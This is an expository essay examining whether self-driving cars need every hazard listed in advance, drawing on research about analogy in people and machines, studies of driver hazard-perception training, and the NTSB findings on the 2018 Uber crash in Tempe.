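# Must self-driving cars be given every hazard in advance, or can they generalise from similar cases?

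## The argument and what it assumes

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that does all the driving itself, at least within stated limits, with no person at the wheel responsible for it. Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers. *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, an essay from about 2017 by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes the levels. Up to Level 2, a person drives or supervises. At Level 3, the person may look away in limited settings such as freeways but must stay ready to take over. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself in all but a few environments, and a Level 5 vehicle drives itself anywhere it may legally go. Autonomous vehicles are those at Levels 4 and 5, where no driver stands by to correct a mistake.

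A hazard is a circumstance on or near the road that can lead to harm unless the driver responds to it. Most hazards are ordinary, such as a car braking ahead. Others are odd enough that an engineer might never think of them, and one argument about autonomous vehicles starts there. Suppose a dog chases a cat into the street, or a child wobbles along on a bicycle, or a senior falls while crossing, or a child's wagon rolls off the pavement. A human driver who has never met any of these will probably still slow down. The argument runs as follows:

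1. Dangerous circumstances are open-ended. Nobody can write down the last one.
2. People cope with a new danger by analogy: they liken it to a danger they already know and act accordingly.
3. Machines lack this ability.
4. So people must put a representation of every dangerous circumstance into the machine beforehand.

If dangerous circumstances really are open-ended, the argument's conclusion requires something nobody can do. Engineers could not follow it, and it would mean that no autonomous vehicle can ever be safe.

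The argument also assumes that if machines cannot draw analogies, they need a ready-made entry for each hazard. But there may be other ways to handle the unfamiliar. A vehicle that brakes for any solid thing in its path needs neither an analogy nor an entry for wagons. Much of the dispute is about whether such general responses go far enough.

The worry about endless lists is older than autonomous vehicles. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, tried to express common-sense knowledge in formal logic and ran into what he called the qualification problem, which is that the conditions on a rule cannot all be written down. For example, a rule for crossing a river by rowboat requires that the oars be present and unbroken and that the boat not leak, and anyone can add another condition to the list. McCarthy's remedy was a form of reasoning called circumscription, which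 the philosopher Paul Thagard (2026), in *AI Boom or Doom?*, dates to 1980. Roughly, it lets a program assume that nothing is abnormal unless it has information to the contrary. That default is sensible for a rowboat, but on a road the abnormal case is often the one that injures someone, so the vehicle still needs a way to detect it.

### How a vehicle drives itself

Engineers commonly describe a robot vehicle as a system that senses, plans and acts, and *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024) starts from that description. In practice there are more steps. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar maps the surroundings in three dimensions with laser pulses. Perception software sorts these signals into objects, each with a position, a speed and usually a class such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over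 the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a path and a speed that keep clear of those positions, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second.

The four hazards cause difficulty at different points in this chain. The perception software may have no class for a child's wagon. A senior who falls is an ordinary pedestrian until the fall, then lies on the road in a shape that few pedestrians have. A child on a bicycle is easy to classify but hard to predict. The difficulty with the dog and the cat is the relation between them, since a driver who sees a cat bolt into the road has reason to expect something behind it.

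In a modular system, separate parts do the perceiving, predicting and planning, and engineers can inspect and change each one. Chris Urmson, then director of Google's self-driving car program, held that an autonomous car requires a perception component, a mission-planning component and a "behavioral executive", according to Automotive IQ's *Autonomous cars with learner plates*. An end-to-end model is one trained network that goes from sensor data to a planned path. Training adjusts the network's many numbers step by step until its output is close to what the trainers want, such as the path a good human driver took. Something that responds to wagons may form inside the network, but there is no list of classes that an engineer could open and extend. Some designs fall between these two.

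An engineer working on a modular system can at least identify where an entry for wagons would go. With an end-to-end model, the only direct way to add wagons is to change the training data.

### What it means to load a hazard

Thagard defines a representation broadly, as a structure or process that stands for something. He adds that a trained network as a whole can represent things in the world, although no single number in it does. By that definition, a vehicle could have a representation of a child's wagon that nobody supplied. The argument depends on the narrower idea of an explicit representation, which is an entry for a particular hazard that people deliberately put into the system. Even this narrower idea covers three different activities, and the argument is stronger for some of them than for others.

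An engineer can give a car a hazard in advance by writing a rule or adding an object class. Early driving software relied heavily on this, and Automotive IQ observes that people had explicitly programmed many of the best-performing algorithms in cars with laser sensors. If this is what "given in advance" means, a single counterexample refutes the conclusion that cars must be given every hazard in advance. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, claimed to have one. Its *Scenes from the street, July 2015* (2015) grants that teaching a car every possible situation is "not feasible", and then describes a car meeting a dog-powered skateboard. Nobody had programmed the car for dog-powered skateboards, but its software detected a person and how that person was moving, and the car slowed down and gave them space.

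This is the company's own account of one encounter, with no count of the encounters that went badly. It also leaves room for the argument, because the car could already detect people and lacked only an entry for this particular combination. The length of the list therefore depends on how broad its entries are. A wagon can be listed as a wagon, a small wheeled object or a thing in the road. Broader entries cover more cases but carry less information about each. For example, a designer of unmanned military vehicles told Scientific American that a speed bump and a dog may be roughly the same size and shape, though a car should drive over only the speed bump.

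A safety rule can also cover one hazard correctly but not the next. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* describes a vehicle following another on a highway at a distance its safety rule allows. The vehicle in front comes up on a broken-down truck and, without braking, changes lanes at the last moment. The follower now has a stationary truck ahead of it, but the safe distance it kept was from the vehicle that changed lanes. The paper concludes that adding cases to a safety strategy is not enough on its own.

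The second way to load a hazard is to supply training examples, such as labelled pictures of wagons or recordings of drivers who steered around them. The argument's conclusion is then that every hazard must appear in the training data. No real wagon will match a training picture exactly, so the method depends on some generalisation, which is correct behaviour in cases that engineers did not use to build or train the system. Only measurement can show how far a system generalises. A network trained on prams and shopping trolleys might handle a wagon well, or it might fail.

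Suitable training examples are hard to get. According to a spring 2025 lecture at the University of Illinois, paying people to label handwritten digits is cheap, but staging a potential accident so that a vehicle can learn to avoid it is neither easy nor cheap. Companies therefore generate much of this material in simulation. Examples can also teach the wrong lesson. In *Driverless Vehicles*, the commentator who writes as sshwartz imagines a system whose training pictures show every dog outdoors and every cat inside a house. The system may learn to sort the animals by their surroundings, and could then mistake a cat in the street for a dog.

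Finally, people can load a hazard as a test. They write a scenario, which describes a traffic situation by its road, actors and movements, and require the vehicle to handle it before release. Nothing in the vehicle needs to correspond to the falling senior, because only the examiners need that entry. The argument is weak here as a claim about what machines can do, because a vehicle might pass the test by any means, including generalisation. It is most reasonable here as practical advice, since a company that knows of a hazard has little excuse for not testing it.

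A reader of Brooks's essay, whom Brooks addresses as Brad, defended enumeration, the strategy of listing hazards one by one and providing for each. He wrote that companies put every strange thing they encounter into a simulator, generate a thousand variants of the important ones, and test every new version of the software against them all. On his account, this reduces the number of troublesome situations but not to zero, and a person at a control centre handles the rest. He also remarked that humans fail in strange road situations all the time and are allowed to drive anyway. This last point is his strongest, because the argument against enumeration requires provision for every danger, a standard that no human driver has met.

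Brooks replied that the teams building those simulators agree there is a long tail that will take a long time to fill out. The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Any of them may be an edge case, a situation that is missing or under-represented in the system's training data, whether or not people find it unusual. A child on a bicycle, for example, would be an edge case for a system trained only on freeway data.

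Companies can shorten the list by restricting the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself (its operational design domain). sshwartz thinks anticipating every edge case may be impossible in general but is easier for slow shuttles on a corporate campus than for consumer cars that can go anywhere, with taxis in small, heavily mapped areas in between. Restricting the domain helps a good deal with road layouts and weather but less with the four hazards, because a dog can also chase a cat on a corporate campus.

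### Who holds the premises, and when they said so

Hardly anyone disputes that no list could cover every dangerous situation a car might meet. Waymo acknowledged this in 2015 while promoting its own cars. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a research survey, also states that nobody can train a model for every scenario that could happen on the road.

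Brooks made the case with examples from his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a single stopped vehicle can block a one-way street. Whether to sound the horn depends on why the vehicle stopped. A driver who is texting will move after a gentle toot, a delivery driver who has gone into a building will not, and someone helping a frail person out of a car deserves patience. On another morning, construction closed the only legal turn and Brooks had to drive the wrong way down a one-way street. He suspected that people would end up wanting cars "as intelligent as a human" to handle such situations well. His examples are good evidence that the list of such situations never ends, but weaker evidence of danger, since a car that never sounds its horn, or sits stuck at a closed junction, is mostly a nuisance. He expected the problems to be solved over decades, and objected to forecasts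 of driverless cars by 2020.

Two other critics tie the open-ended list of hazards to common sense. The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in his 2017 book *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, argued that training on past cases is not enough when rare events together make up much of what a system will meet, and that people fall back on common sense in such events. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a similar objection through the late 2010s and early 2020s about outliers, the unusual cases that nobody can list in advance. Thagard reports Marcus's view that generative AI cannot capture what every toddler learns about things like containers, and replies that Marcus found real problems but overgeneralised from them.

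Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has worked on analogy since the 1980s, is the clearest advocate of the premise about people. In a July 2021 interview, Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she said that self-driving cars do not know what to do in situations even slightly different from their training, whereas people use analogies to previous experience. In 2019, Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* quoted her on a driver who rounds a curve and finds something in the road. The driver can run over a paper bag or a lost shoe, but should swerve around broken glass and stop for a dog. Mitchell doubted that more training data alone would be enough.

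Mitchell therefore accepts the premises about people and machines, at least as of 2021, but does not draw the argument's conclusion. She proposes building machines that can make analogies rather than giving them a longer list of hazards.

Engineers draw the same contrast. *Planning Automated Driving with Accident Experience Referencing and Common-sense Inferencing* (2023) says that human drivers use an "empirical comparison method", which gives quick, approximate solutions to unfamiliar problems, while most automated vehicles rely on logic computing. It rates those vehicles far above people in sensing accuracy and response, but far below them in understanding an unfamiliar environment. Human drivers also draw on data, though. *Where Drivers Still Beat Autonomous Systems, and Why it Matters*, in the trade publication Robotics and Automation News, oversimplifies when it claims that they need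 no earlier exposure to a strange scene because they "reason by analogy rather than data". The Next Web (2021) gives the example of a driver who knows that a pile of glass will stay put as the car approaches and that a flock of birds will probably fly off. The driver could predict this by comparing these birds to other birds, but also from plain knowledge of what birds do, which people gather from a lifetime of data.

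The premise about machines is the one most likely to go out of date. A text from 2012 held that a human who sees a ball roll into the road might expect a child to follow, and that artificial intelligence could not yet make this inference. The British risk scholar John Adams, in *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem*, considered this already out of date. He wrote that programming a car to anticipate the child was the easy part, and that programming its response was tricky. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) warned that software might miss an unfamiliar road sign that a person would work out from context. *What self-driving cars can’t recognize* (2019) discussed deer, moose and cows, which look alike at the roadside but behave differently. In it, Danny Shapiro of the chipmaker Nvidia explained that a system with no training on such an animal would still detect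 that something was there. That is enough for the car to slow down, but possibly not enough to predict which way the animal will go.

Andrew Ng, a former Baidu executive and a prominent promoter of self-driving cars, was more confident. In an exchange from about 2018 that Brooks reproduced on his blog, Ng said he thought many teams could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick in a crosswalk even if their systems had never encountered one. He offered no test to support this opinion. He also proposed that governments ask people to be lawful and considerate, which seems unnecessary if the cars can already cope.

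Thagard has changed his mind most openly. In a 2021 book he rated the leading AI models low on a set of abilities that included analogy, and he expected the gaps to take centuries to fill. "I have never been so wrong so fast," he writes in the draft of January 2026. Chatbots prompted the change, and skill with analogies in text does not prove skill in traffic. However, he also cites driverless cars as evidence that machines can learn from sensors how to operate in the world. Mitchell's statements about cars date from 2019 and 2021 and concern the systems of those years, so the later sections test them and the rest of the argument against present vehicles.

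## Analogy in people and in machines

According to the argument's second and third premises, people can reason by analogy but machines cannot. Reasoning by analogy means carrying a conclusion from one case to another because the relations among their parts match, even if the objects look different. The psychologist Dedre Gentner published the best-known account of analogy, structure-mapping theory, in 1983, and by 1986 she and her colleagues had a computer program that followed it. Machines have therefore been drawing analogies of some kind for forty years, but the kind matters for a car.

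### How an analogy works

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes three stages of analogy. A person facing a new case retrieves a known one from memory, maps it onto the new case, and evaluates the result. During mapping, the person lines up the relations in the two cases and then carries over to the new one whatever only the known case has.

Gentner and Forbus (2025) use a short example to show how analogy lines up two situations: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." A reader who lines up the two chases pairs the animals by role, so Fido corresponds to Fluffy as the chaser, and Fluffy corresponds to Squeaky as the one chased. The reader cannot also pair Fluffy with Fluffy, because each thing in one sentence can have only one partner in the other.

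Roles matter on the road too. When a dog is chasing a cat across a street, the driver should look where the cat came from, because the dog will come from there. When the cat is hunting a bird, the bird is ahead of it and there is probably nothing behind. The cat looks the same in both scenes, so a driver who reacts only to the sight of a cat will not know where to look.

The relations need not be identical, but they must share a core of meaning. Gentner and Forbus give the example of a dog racing around after another animal and a woman repeatedly texting a man, which a reader can treat as two cases of pursuit. People also prefer matches in which a larger relation, such as causation, connects the smaller ones. Gentner and Forbus compare heat flowing from hot coffee to an ice cube with water flowing from a beaker to a vial. The beaker is wider than the vial and has higher pressure. Either fact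 could match the coffee being hotter than the ice, but only the difference in pressure makes the water flow, so people keep the pressure and drop the width.

This process produces only candidate inferences. According to Gentner, an inference must fit the matched structure and not contradict what the person already knows about the new case. If the person has a goal, the inference should also be relevant to it.

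### From a ball to a wagon and a cat

A driver may know one case well, in which a ball rolls into the road and a child runs after it. The driver knows that people watch what they are chasing rather than the traffic, and that the child therefore enters the road without looking. This causal link makes the case worth remembering.

Suppose a child's wagon rolls out between two parked cars. The driver has never seen this, but a wagon is a moving toy, so the ball comes easily to mind. The driver matches the wagon to the ball, which entered the road first. Nobody has appeared behind the wagon yet, but the driver infers from the known case that a child may follow without looking. The driver then checks this inference against the scene. The parked cars could hide a child, which supports it. An adult on the pavement holding a child by the hand would count against it. Slowing down does little harm,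 so the driver can do it before finishing the check.

Next a cat runs out. It looks nothing like a ball, and it moves by itself. But if the driver thinks of the ball as something that another creature is chasing, the cat fits the same role. The driver can then infer that a pursuer may follow, intent on the cat and paying no attention to cars.

| Role | Ball (known case) | Wagon | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
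| Enters the road first | Ball | Wagon | Cat |
| Pursuer, perhaps still out of sight | Child | Child | Dog |
| What the pursuer attends to | The ball | The wagon | The cat |
| Inference | A child enters without looking | A child enters without looking | A dog enters without looking |
| Resemblance to the ball | – | Some | Almost none |

The cat case also differs from the ball case in ways the check should catch. The child runs because the ball is rolling away, but the cat runs because the dog is already chasing it. A ball in a residential street nearly always has a person behind it, while a cat may run for many reasons, so a lone cat is weaker evidence of a pursuer. The right response may also differ, since a driver with a truck close behind might brake as hard as possible for a child but less hard for a dog.

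Sorting hazards by appearance would group them differently. A pumpkin that drops off a farm truck looks and rolls much like a ball, but no child is likely to run after it. A system that compared only shapes and colours would put the pumpkin with the ball and leave out the cat.

The ball example does not help the driver predict what a senior who falls will do, because nobody in that scene is chasing anything. The driver needs a different known case, perhaps a cyclist who fell off a bike and could not get up quickly. One good case covers many similar hazards, but a driver still needs many such cases.

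### What people actually remember

The cat example assumes that the driver thinks of the ball, but research on memory gives reason to doubt this. In early laboratory studies, participants memorised a set of cases and later met new ones. Gentner reports that they tended to recall old cases that looked similar on the surface and mostly failed to recall those that shared the new case's relations and would have helped them.

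Critics objected that memorising material for an experimenter is unlike ordinary life. In one study, people who had to make a persuasive argument produced many more analogies than people with a memory task. But they might have invented those analogies rather than remembered them. In 2015, Trench and Minervino tried to settle this with popular films their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Each participant read a scenario analogous to one in a film and had to argue from an analogy. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% retrieved and used the film, but only 30% did so when the surface resemblance was weak.

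If drivers are anything like those participants, many of them would see the cat and never think of the ball. But Gentner gives two reasons why this may matter less than it seems. In ordinary life, things that look alike often behave alike, so a case recalled for its surface similarity often shares the right relations too. People also get better at recalling cases by their relations alone as they gain expertise in a field.

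Repeated comparison can also leave a person with an abstract pattern, which psychologists call a schema. An experienced driver may know that something darting into the road is often followed by something else, without having to recall any particular ball. Most good drivers probably cope this way, since a fresh analogy takes time. Gentner and Forbus describe an experiment in which people judged metaphors such as "Some salesmen are bulldozers" under time pressure. With 500 milliseconds to answer, people found the reversed version ("Some bulldozers are salesmen") just as comprehensible. By 1,600 milliseconds they strongly preferred the original. Gentner and Forbus infer that people line up the two sides of the metaphor early and draw the inference later. Reading metaphors is very different from driving, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 22 metres in 1,600 milliseconds.

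So premise 2 conflates two human abilities, drawing an analogy to a single remembered case and applying a general pattern learned from many cases. They look alike from outside because a driver using either one slows down for the wagon. Applying a learned pattern is closer to what engineers hope a trained network will do.

### How well drivers anticipate hazards

Psychologists have measured how early drivers notice danger, a skill they call hazard perception. In some studies, participants watch road clips and press a button when they spot a hazard. In others, they drive a simulator while an eye tracker records whether they look where a hazard might come from.

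Experienced drivers anticipate many more hazards than untrained novices do. In *Long Term Effects of Hazard Anticipation Training on Novice Drivers*, Taylor, Masserang and colleagues (2011) tested novices on the open road up to a year after training. Samuel, Zafian and colleagues report the results in a later study, *Can Young Drivers Learn to Anticipate Hidden Hazards*. Training raised the share of hazards that novices anticipated from 38% to 62%, while experienced drivers anticipated 82%. In *Detecting Transfer of Training Through Simulator Scenario Design*, Allen, Park and colleagues attribute novices' poor performance to incomplete mental models of roadway hazards.

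*Cross-cultural effects on drivers' hazard perception*, by Lim, Sheppard and Crundall, compared drivers from Malaysia and the United Kingdom on clips from both countries. The two groups looked at the clips and responded to them in mostly similar ways, but familiarity also helped: drivers spotted hazards sooner when they knew the kind of road and the kind of hazard. However, Malaysian drivers needed more danger before they called a situation hazardous, possibly because their roads are more dangerous. A late button press can therefore mean that a driver saw the hazard but was not worried by it.

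Premise 2 concerns new hazards, so the most relevant experiments train people on some hazards and test them on others. Samuel and colleagues randomly assigned 48 drivers aged 18 to 22 to two groups of 24. One group trained with Road Aware, a computer program in which they pointed out possible hazards during simulated drives and received corrections. The other group watched traffic videos without useful feedback. Both groups then drove through five simulated situations that were not in the program, such as a hidden merge lane. The trained drivers looked towards the potential hazard 80% of the time, compared with 46% for the other group.

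In those five situations, the reason for the danger was very similar to the reason in training, but the surroundings were different. The experiment is therefore close to a test of structure mapping in driving, because the relations stay the same while the appearance changes. The result is encouraging, but the insurer State Farm both developed Road Aware and funded the study.

Earlier training programs did much worse than Road Aware at intersections that drivers had not trained on. In the simulator, drivers trained with RAPT-2 scored 29%, against 23% for a placebo group. With its successor, RAPT-3, the figures on real roads were 24% and 14%. Samuel and colleagues think Road Aware did better largely because it contained many varied intersections, whereas RAPT-3 showed only one example of each type of scenario. If they are right, people learn to recognise a hazard in a new setting much as trained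 networks do, from many varied examples.

Vlakveld, Romoser and colleagues (2011), in *Do crashes and near crashes in simulator-based training…*, tested drivers on hazards less like those in training. They compared 18 trained novices with 18 untrained ones. When the hazards were similar to those in training but in a new environment, trained drivers looked at the dangerous area 84% of the time and untrained drivers 57%. When the hazards were different, the figures were 71% and 53%, so the advantage from training shrank from 27 percentage points to 18. The training did transfer to different hazards, but trained drivers still failed to look at more than a quarter of them.

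Transfer can also depend on whether the hazard is visible. Kahana-Levy, Shavitzky-Golkin and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating hazard awareness skills among drivers regardless of age and experience*, tested 53 drivers. They showed 16 novices and 21 experienced drivers the same three hazard clips three times each, mixed in with harmless ones, and left another 16 novices untrained. Everyone then watched a new clip in which a roller-blader skates beside parked cars and suddenly bursts into the road. About six of the trained novices (37%) responded before he entered the road, compared with about three of the untrained ones (19%). In another new clip, a stopped car hid a pedestrian at a crossing. Training did not significantly improve detection of that hazard, although trained drivers reacted faster once the pedestrian appeared. With groups this small and only one clip per type of hazard, the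 difference between the two results could easily be due to chance or to the particular clips used.

The wider literature is mixed. Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education*, pooled 57 papers on road users and found that training improved drivers' scores by 0.78 standard deviations, a large effect. They cautioned that researchers still need to find out whether the skill lasts and changes responses on real roads. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Simulator-Based Evaluation of Two Hazard Anticipation Training Programs for Novice Drivers* (2020) tested 109 newly licensed teenagers and found few significant effects, but warned that this does not prove the training fails.

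In the longest follow-up, *Training for the unexpected*, Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes (2026) used 15 years of data on 2,372 Dutch learner and novice drivers. Those who took hazard training on a simulator needed fewer hours of on-road lessons and passed the driving exam in fewer attempts. After they got their licences, though, their violations, errors and accidents were about the same as those of other drivers. Personal characteristics such as gender and licensing age predicted later behaviour better than training did. These results do not show that trained drivers lost the ability to spot hazards, since a driver can spot a hazard and still take the risk.

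Together, these studies support a weaker version of premise 2. People apply what they know about one hazard to another, more reliably when the danger arises for the same reason. They also miss many hazards they could have anticipated. The hazards in these experiments are fairly mild, such as merge lanes, crossings and a skater between parked cars. If even trained drivers overlook some of these, people are unlikely to handle every strange danger by analogy. A machine could therefore match an ordinary driver while falling well short of the ability that premise 2 describes.

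### Programs that draw analogies

Structure mapping in a computer shows that premise 3 is partly wrong and partly right. The structure-mapping engine, a program from 1986 that researchers still use, takes as input a description of each case as a network of things and relations. If a person described the ball and the cat to it, the engine would work in three stages. It would first match every pair of identical relations, even where the matches contradict one another, so the ball might correspond to both the cat and the dog. It would then group the matches into consistent clusters and favour those with deeper structure, such as a causal link between the pursuit and the pursuer entering the road. Finally, it would merge compatible clusters, starting with the best, and infer that something is following the cat and will not look.

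The engine draws analogies by the same theory that describes analogy in people, and nobody has to list cats or wagons as hazards for it. People do have to make sure that it receives relations such as "pursues" and "enters". But a list of the relations that matter on a road may be far shorter than a list of hazards, because the same few relations recur in different combinations.

The hard part is getting the description. In earlier research, people mostly wrote them by hand. Gentner and Forbus say that over the past two decades, other systems, including vision and language systems, have usually computed them. One such system, CogSketch, turns drawings into relations such as "above" and "inside". Combined with the engine, it solves Raven's matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern, and scores in the 61st percentile. Unlike "inside", which is visible in a drawing,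 pursuit isn't labelled in a single camera image. A car would have to infer it from how two things move, and one of them may still be behind a parked van.

Speed is another problem. The time needed to find the best match between two networks grows exponentially, in general, with their size, so the engine uses an approximate method. Retrieval from a large memory starts with a quick search, followed by detailed matching. This reproduces the human tendency to remember cases that look alike, which makes it a good model of people, but it is not clear that a car needs the same tendency. Gentner and Forbus mention an information kiosk and student worksheets among the engine's practical uses, neither of which requires a response within half a second.

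Gentner and Forbus, who have a stake in the engine's success, argue that AI more broadly would benefit from this kind of analogy. They say it needs less data than deep learning, learns as it goes and produces models that people can inspect. All three traits would be useful in a vehicle if the relations were available.

### Language models and altered alphabets

Large language models learn from text, without engineers writing down relations for them. The debate over whether they draw analogies began in earnest with a 2022 preprint by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, which appeared in a journal in 2023. The researchers gave human participants and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, problems that included matrix puzzles in text form, word analogies and stories. GPT-3 did well, and the researchers concluded that the ability to draw analogies had emerged from training on text.

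One of their tasks used letter strings. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? The last letter moves one step along the alphabet, so the answer is *ijkm*. A model's training text may contain so many puzzles of this type that the model can answer without working out the relation.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, the advocate of analogy-making machines who also wrote about cars, tested this in 2024. They kept the relation between the strings but changed the alphabet, either by reordering the letters or by using other symbols. Suppose the alphabet begins *b, a, d, c, f, e, h, g, j, i*. If *badc* changes to *badf*, then *fehg* should change to *fehj*, because *j* follows *g*. A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer *fehh*. As *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) summarises the results, people scored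 significantly higher than every language model, and even small changes such as a reordered alphabet made the models significantly worse. Some wrong answers followed a plausible but unintended rule, such as always ending the string with the same letter, which would give *fehf* here.

Gentner thinks these results undermine the claim that GPT models can do true analogical reasoning. The results show that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less flexible than their scores on familiar puzzles suggested. They are weaker evidence that the models failed to identify the relation itself. A model could identify the relation "move one step along" and still get the next letter wrong in an alphabet it has never used.

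Tests with stories point to a similar weakness. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark in which models had to tell deep analogies between stories from superficial resemblances. The models did well when the stories were alike in both surface and structure, and struggled when they were alike only in structure. The cat and the wagon differ in roughly this way. Only 30% of people remembered the useful film when the likeness was only in structure, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. *Structural Ranking* reports another test with stories, in which larger models did better but their advantage shrank as the stories became longer.

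*When Models Know More Than They Say* cites experiments that prompted a model to come up with its own relevant example before solving a problem. This worked better than asking it only to reason step by step, especially with larger models such as GPT-4. The procedure resembles the retrieval stage in Gentner's account, except that the model produces the known case itself and could get it wrong.

Newer models have long since succeeded GPT-3 and GPT-4, and a poor score from either of them cannot establish what a newer model is unable to do. The theoretical dispute is still unresolved. Gentner and Forbus wrote at the end of 2025 that it remained an open question whether generative AI could do analogical processing without a separate system for handling symbols. *When Models Know More Than They Say* also leaves open whether the models form real abstractions or match patterns in a sophisticated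 way.

That dispute may matter less for road vehicles than for psychology, because a pedestrian is equally safe whether the car slowed down because of an abstraction or a pattern. The distinction becomes important if pattern-matching fails suddenly when the surface changes, as it did with the reordered alphabet, and nobody can predict which changes on a road would cause this.

### What a puzzle leaves out

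In an analogy puzzle, the solver is given both cases and told that they are comparable. On the road, nobody tells a driving system that a cat is comparable to a ball, so it must find the known case by itself. Some experimental systems search records of earlier situations, but a system that finds only scenes that look alike will have the same trouble connecting the cat to the ball that people have.

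A puzzle in text also states the relations in words, as in "a dog chased a cat into the road", and identifying those relations is the hard part. A vehicle has to work out from camera images and radar and laser returns, perhaps at night, that one of a few animals moving at the edge of the road is chasing another. A language model that answers the text puzzle perfectly has not shown that it could recognise the scene.

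The other difference is that a model can take as long as necessary over a letter string, while a car approaching the cat has a second or two. The car also has to turn the inference into a suitable amount of braking, allowing for the traffic behind it, without braking for every cat that is merely crossing the street.

Conversely, a driving system might fail every letter-string puzzle and still slow down for the wagon, because it has learned from thousands of recorded drives that people often follow small things that roll out between parked cars. Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that no machine can draw an analogy, but finding out whether a car can recognise a pursuit quickly enough from its own sensors requires tests on driving systems, not puzzles.

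## Writing hazards into the vehicle, and why the list stays incomplete

If a company cannot be sure that its car will work out why a cat bolted, it can follow the argument's advice and write the hazard in. A modular system has places where engineers can enter any hazard they think of. But each hazard needs several entries that depend on one another, and hazards multiply much faster than anyone can write them down.

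### Three entries for a child with a wagon

If an engineer wants a car to handle a child pulling a wagon across a residential street, the perception, prediction and planning systems each need an entry for that case.

In the perception software, a hazard's entry is an object class. The object detector has a fixed set of classes, plus a catch-all label such as "other". To add a wagon, the engineer creates a "wagon" class, and people label enough pictures of wagons for the detector to learn it. Without that class, the detector might label a wagon "other", or label it a vehicle because it has four wheels.

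In the prediction software, the entry lists the movements to expect from that class. A wagon follows the child at about the length of its handle and rolls on for a moment when the child stops. If the child lets go, the wagon may roll downhill and the child may run back for it. Without this entry, the software could label the wagon correctly but still predict that it will stay where it is, and so treat the lane as free when the wagon will be in it.

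The entry in the planner is a rule, such as to wait until the child and the wagon have both left the lane. Without it, the car might brake for the child and then set off through the gap between the child and the wagon, where the handle is.

Prediction and planning use an object's label to look up everything else about it. If the detector labels the wagon a vehicle, the planner's rule about wagons never applies. The label also has to stay the same long enough for the software to work out where the object is going, which did not happen before a fatal crash in 2018.

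### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour (71 kilometres an hour), just under the speed limit. It was a supervised prototype, not yet an autonomous vehicle, and Uber relied on the operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

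The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data and described how its software classified objects and predicted their paths. The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and most classes had typical goals. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a travel lane would normally be to continue along that lane with the traffic. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it.

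The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It treated "other" objects as standing still, and did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, says the software could still predict the path of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk from the person's speed and direction, but only while it kept applying the label "pedestrian". Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and treated it as new.

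The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table gives the labels and predictions that followed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
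| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Almost every time the software relabelled the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and predicted that the object would stay where it was. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for another reading, it applied the usual goal for that class and predicted travel along the lane. Herzberg was walking across the road, as her successive positions would have shown if the software had kept them.

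The software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and only very hard braking could have helped. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any such braking because it worried that false alarms would make the prototype brake violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over. When it ended, the software still could not brake hard, because Uber permitted this only if it would prevent the crash altogether. The car sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. It hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour.

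The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

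Missing entries in the software were therefore only some of the crash's causes. The NTSB listed three reasons why the software failed to predict Herzberg's path: it never labelled her a pedestrian, it dropped her history each time her label changed, and it had no goal for crossing away from a crosswalk. In *New NTSB report is out* (2019), the commentator Brad Templeton argues that the missing goal played no part. He seems right, at least about adding that goal alone, which would probably have changed nothing because a goal for pedestrians cannot help someone the software never labels a pedestrian.

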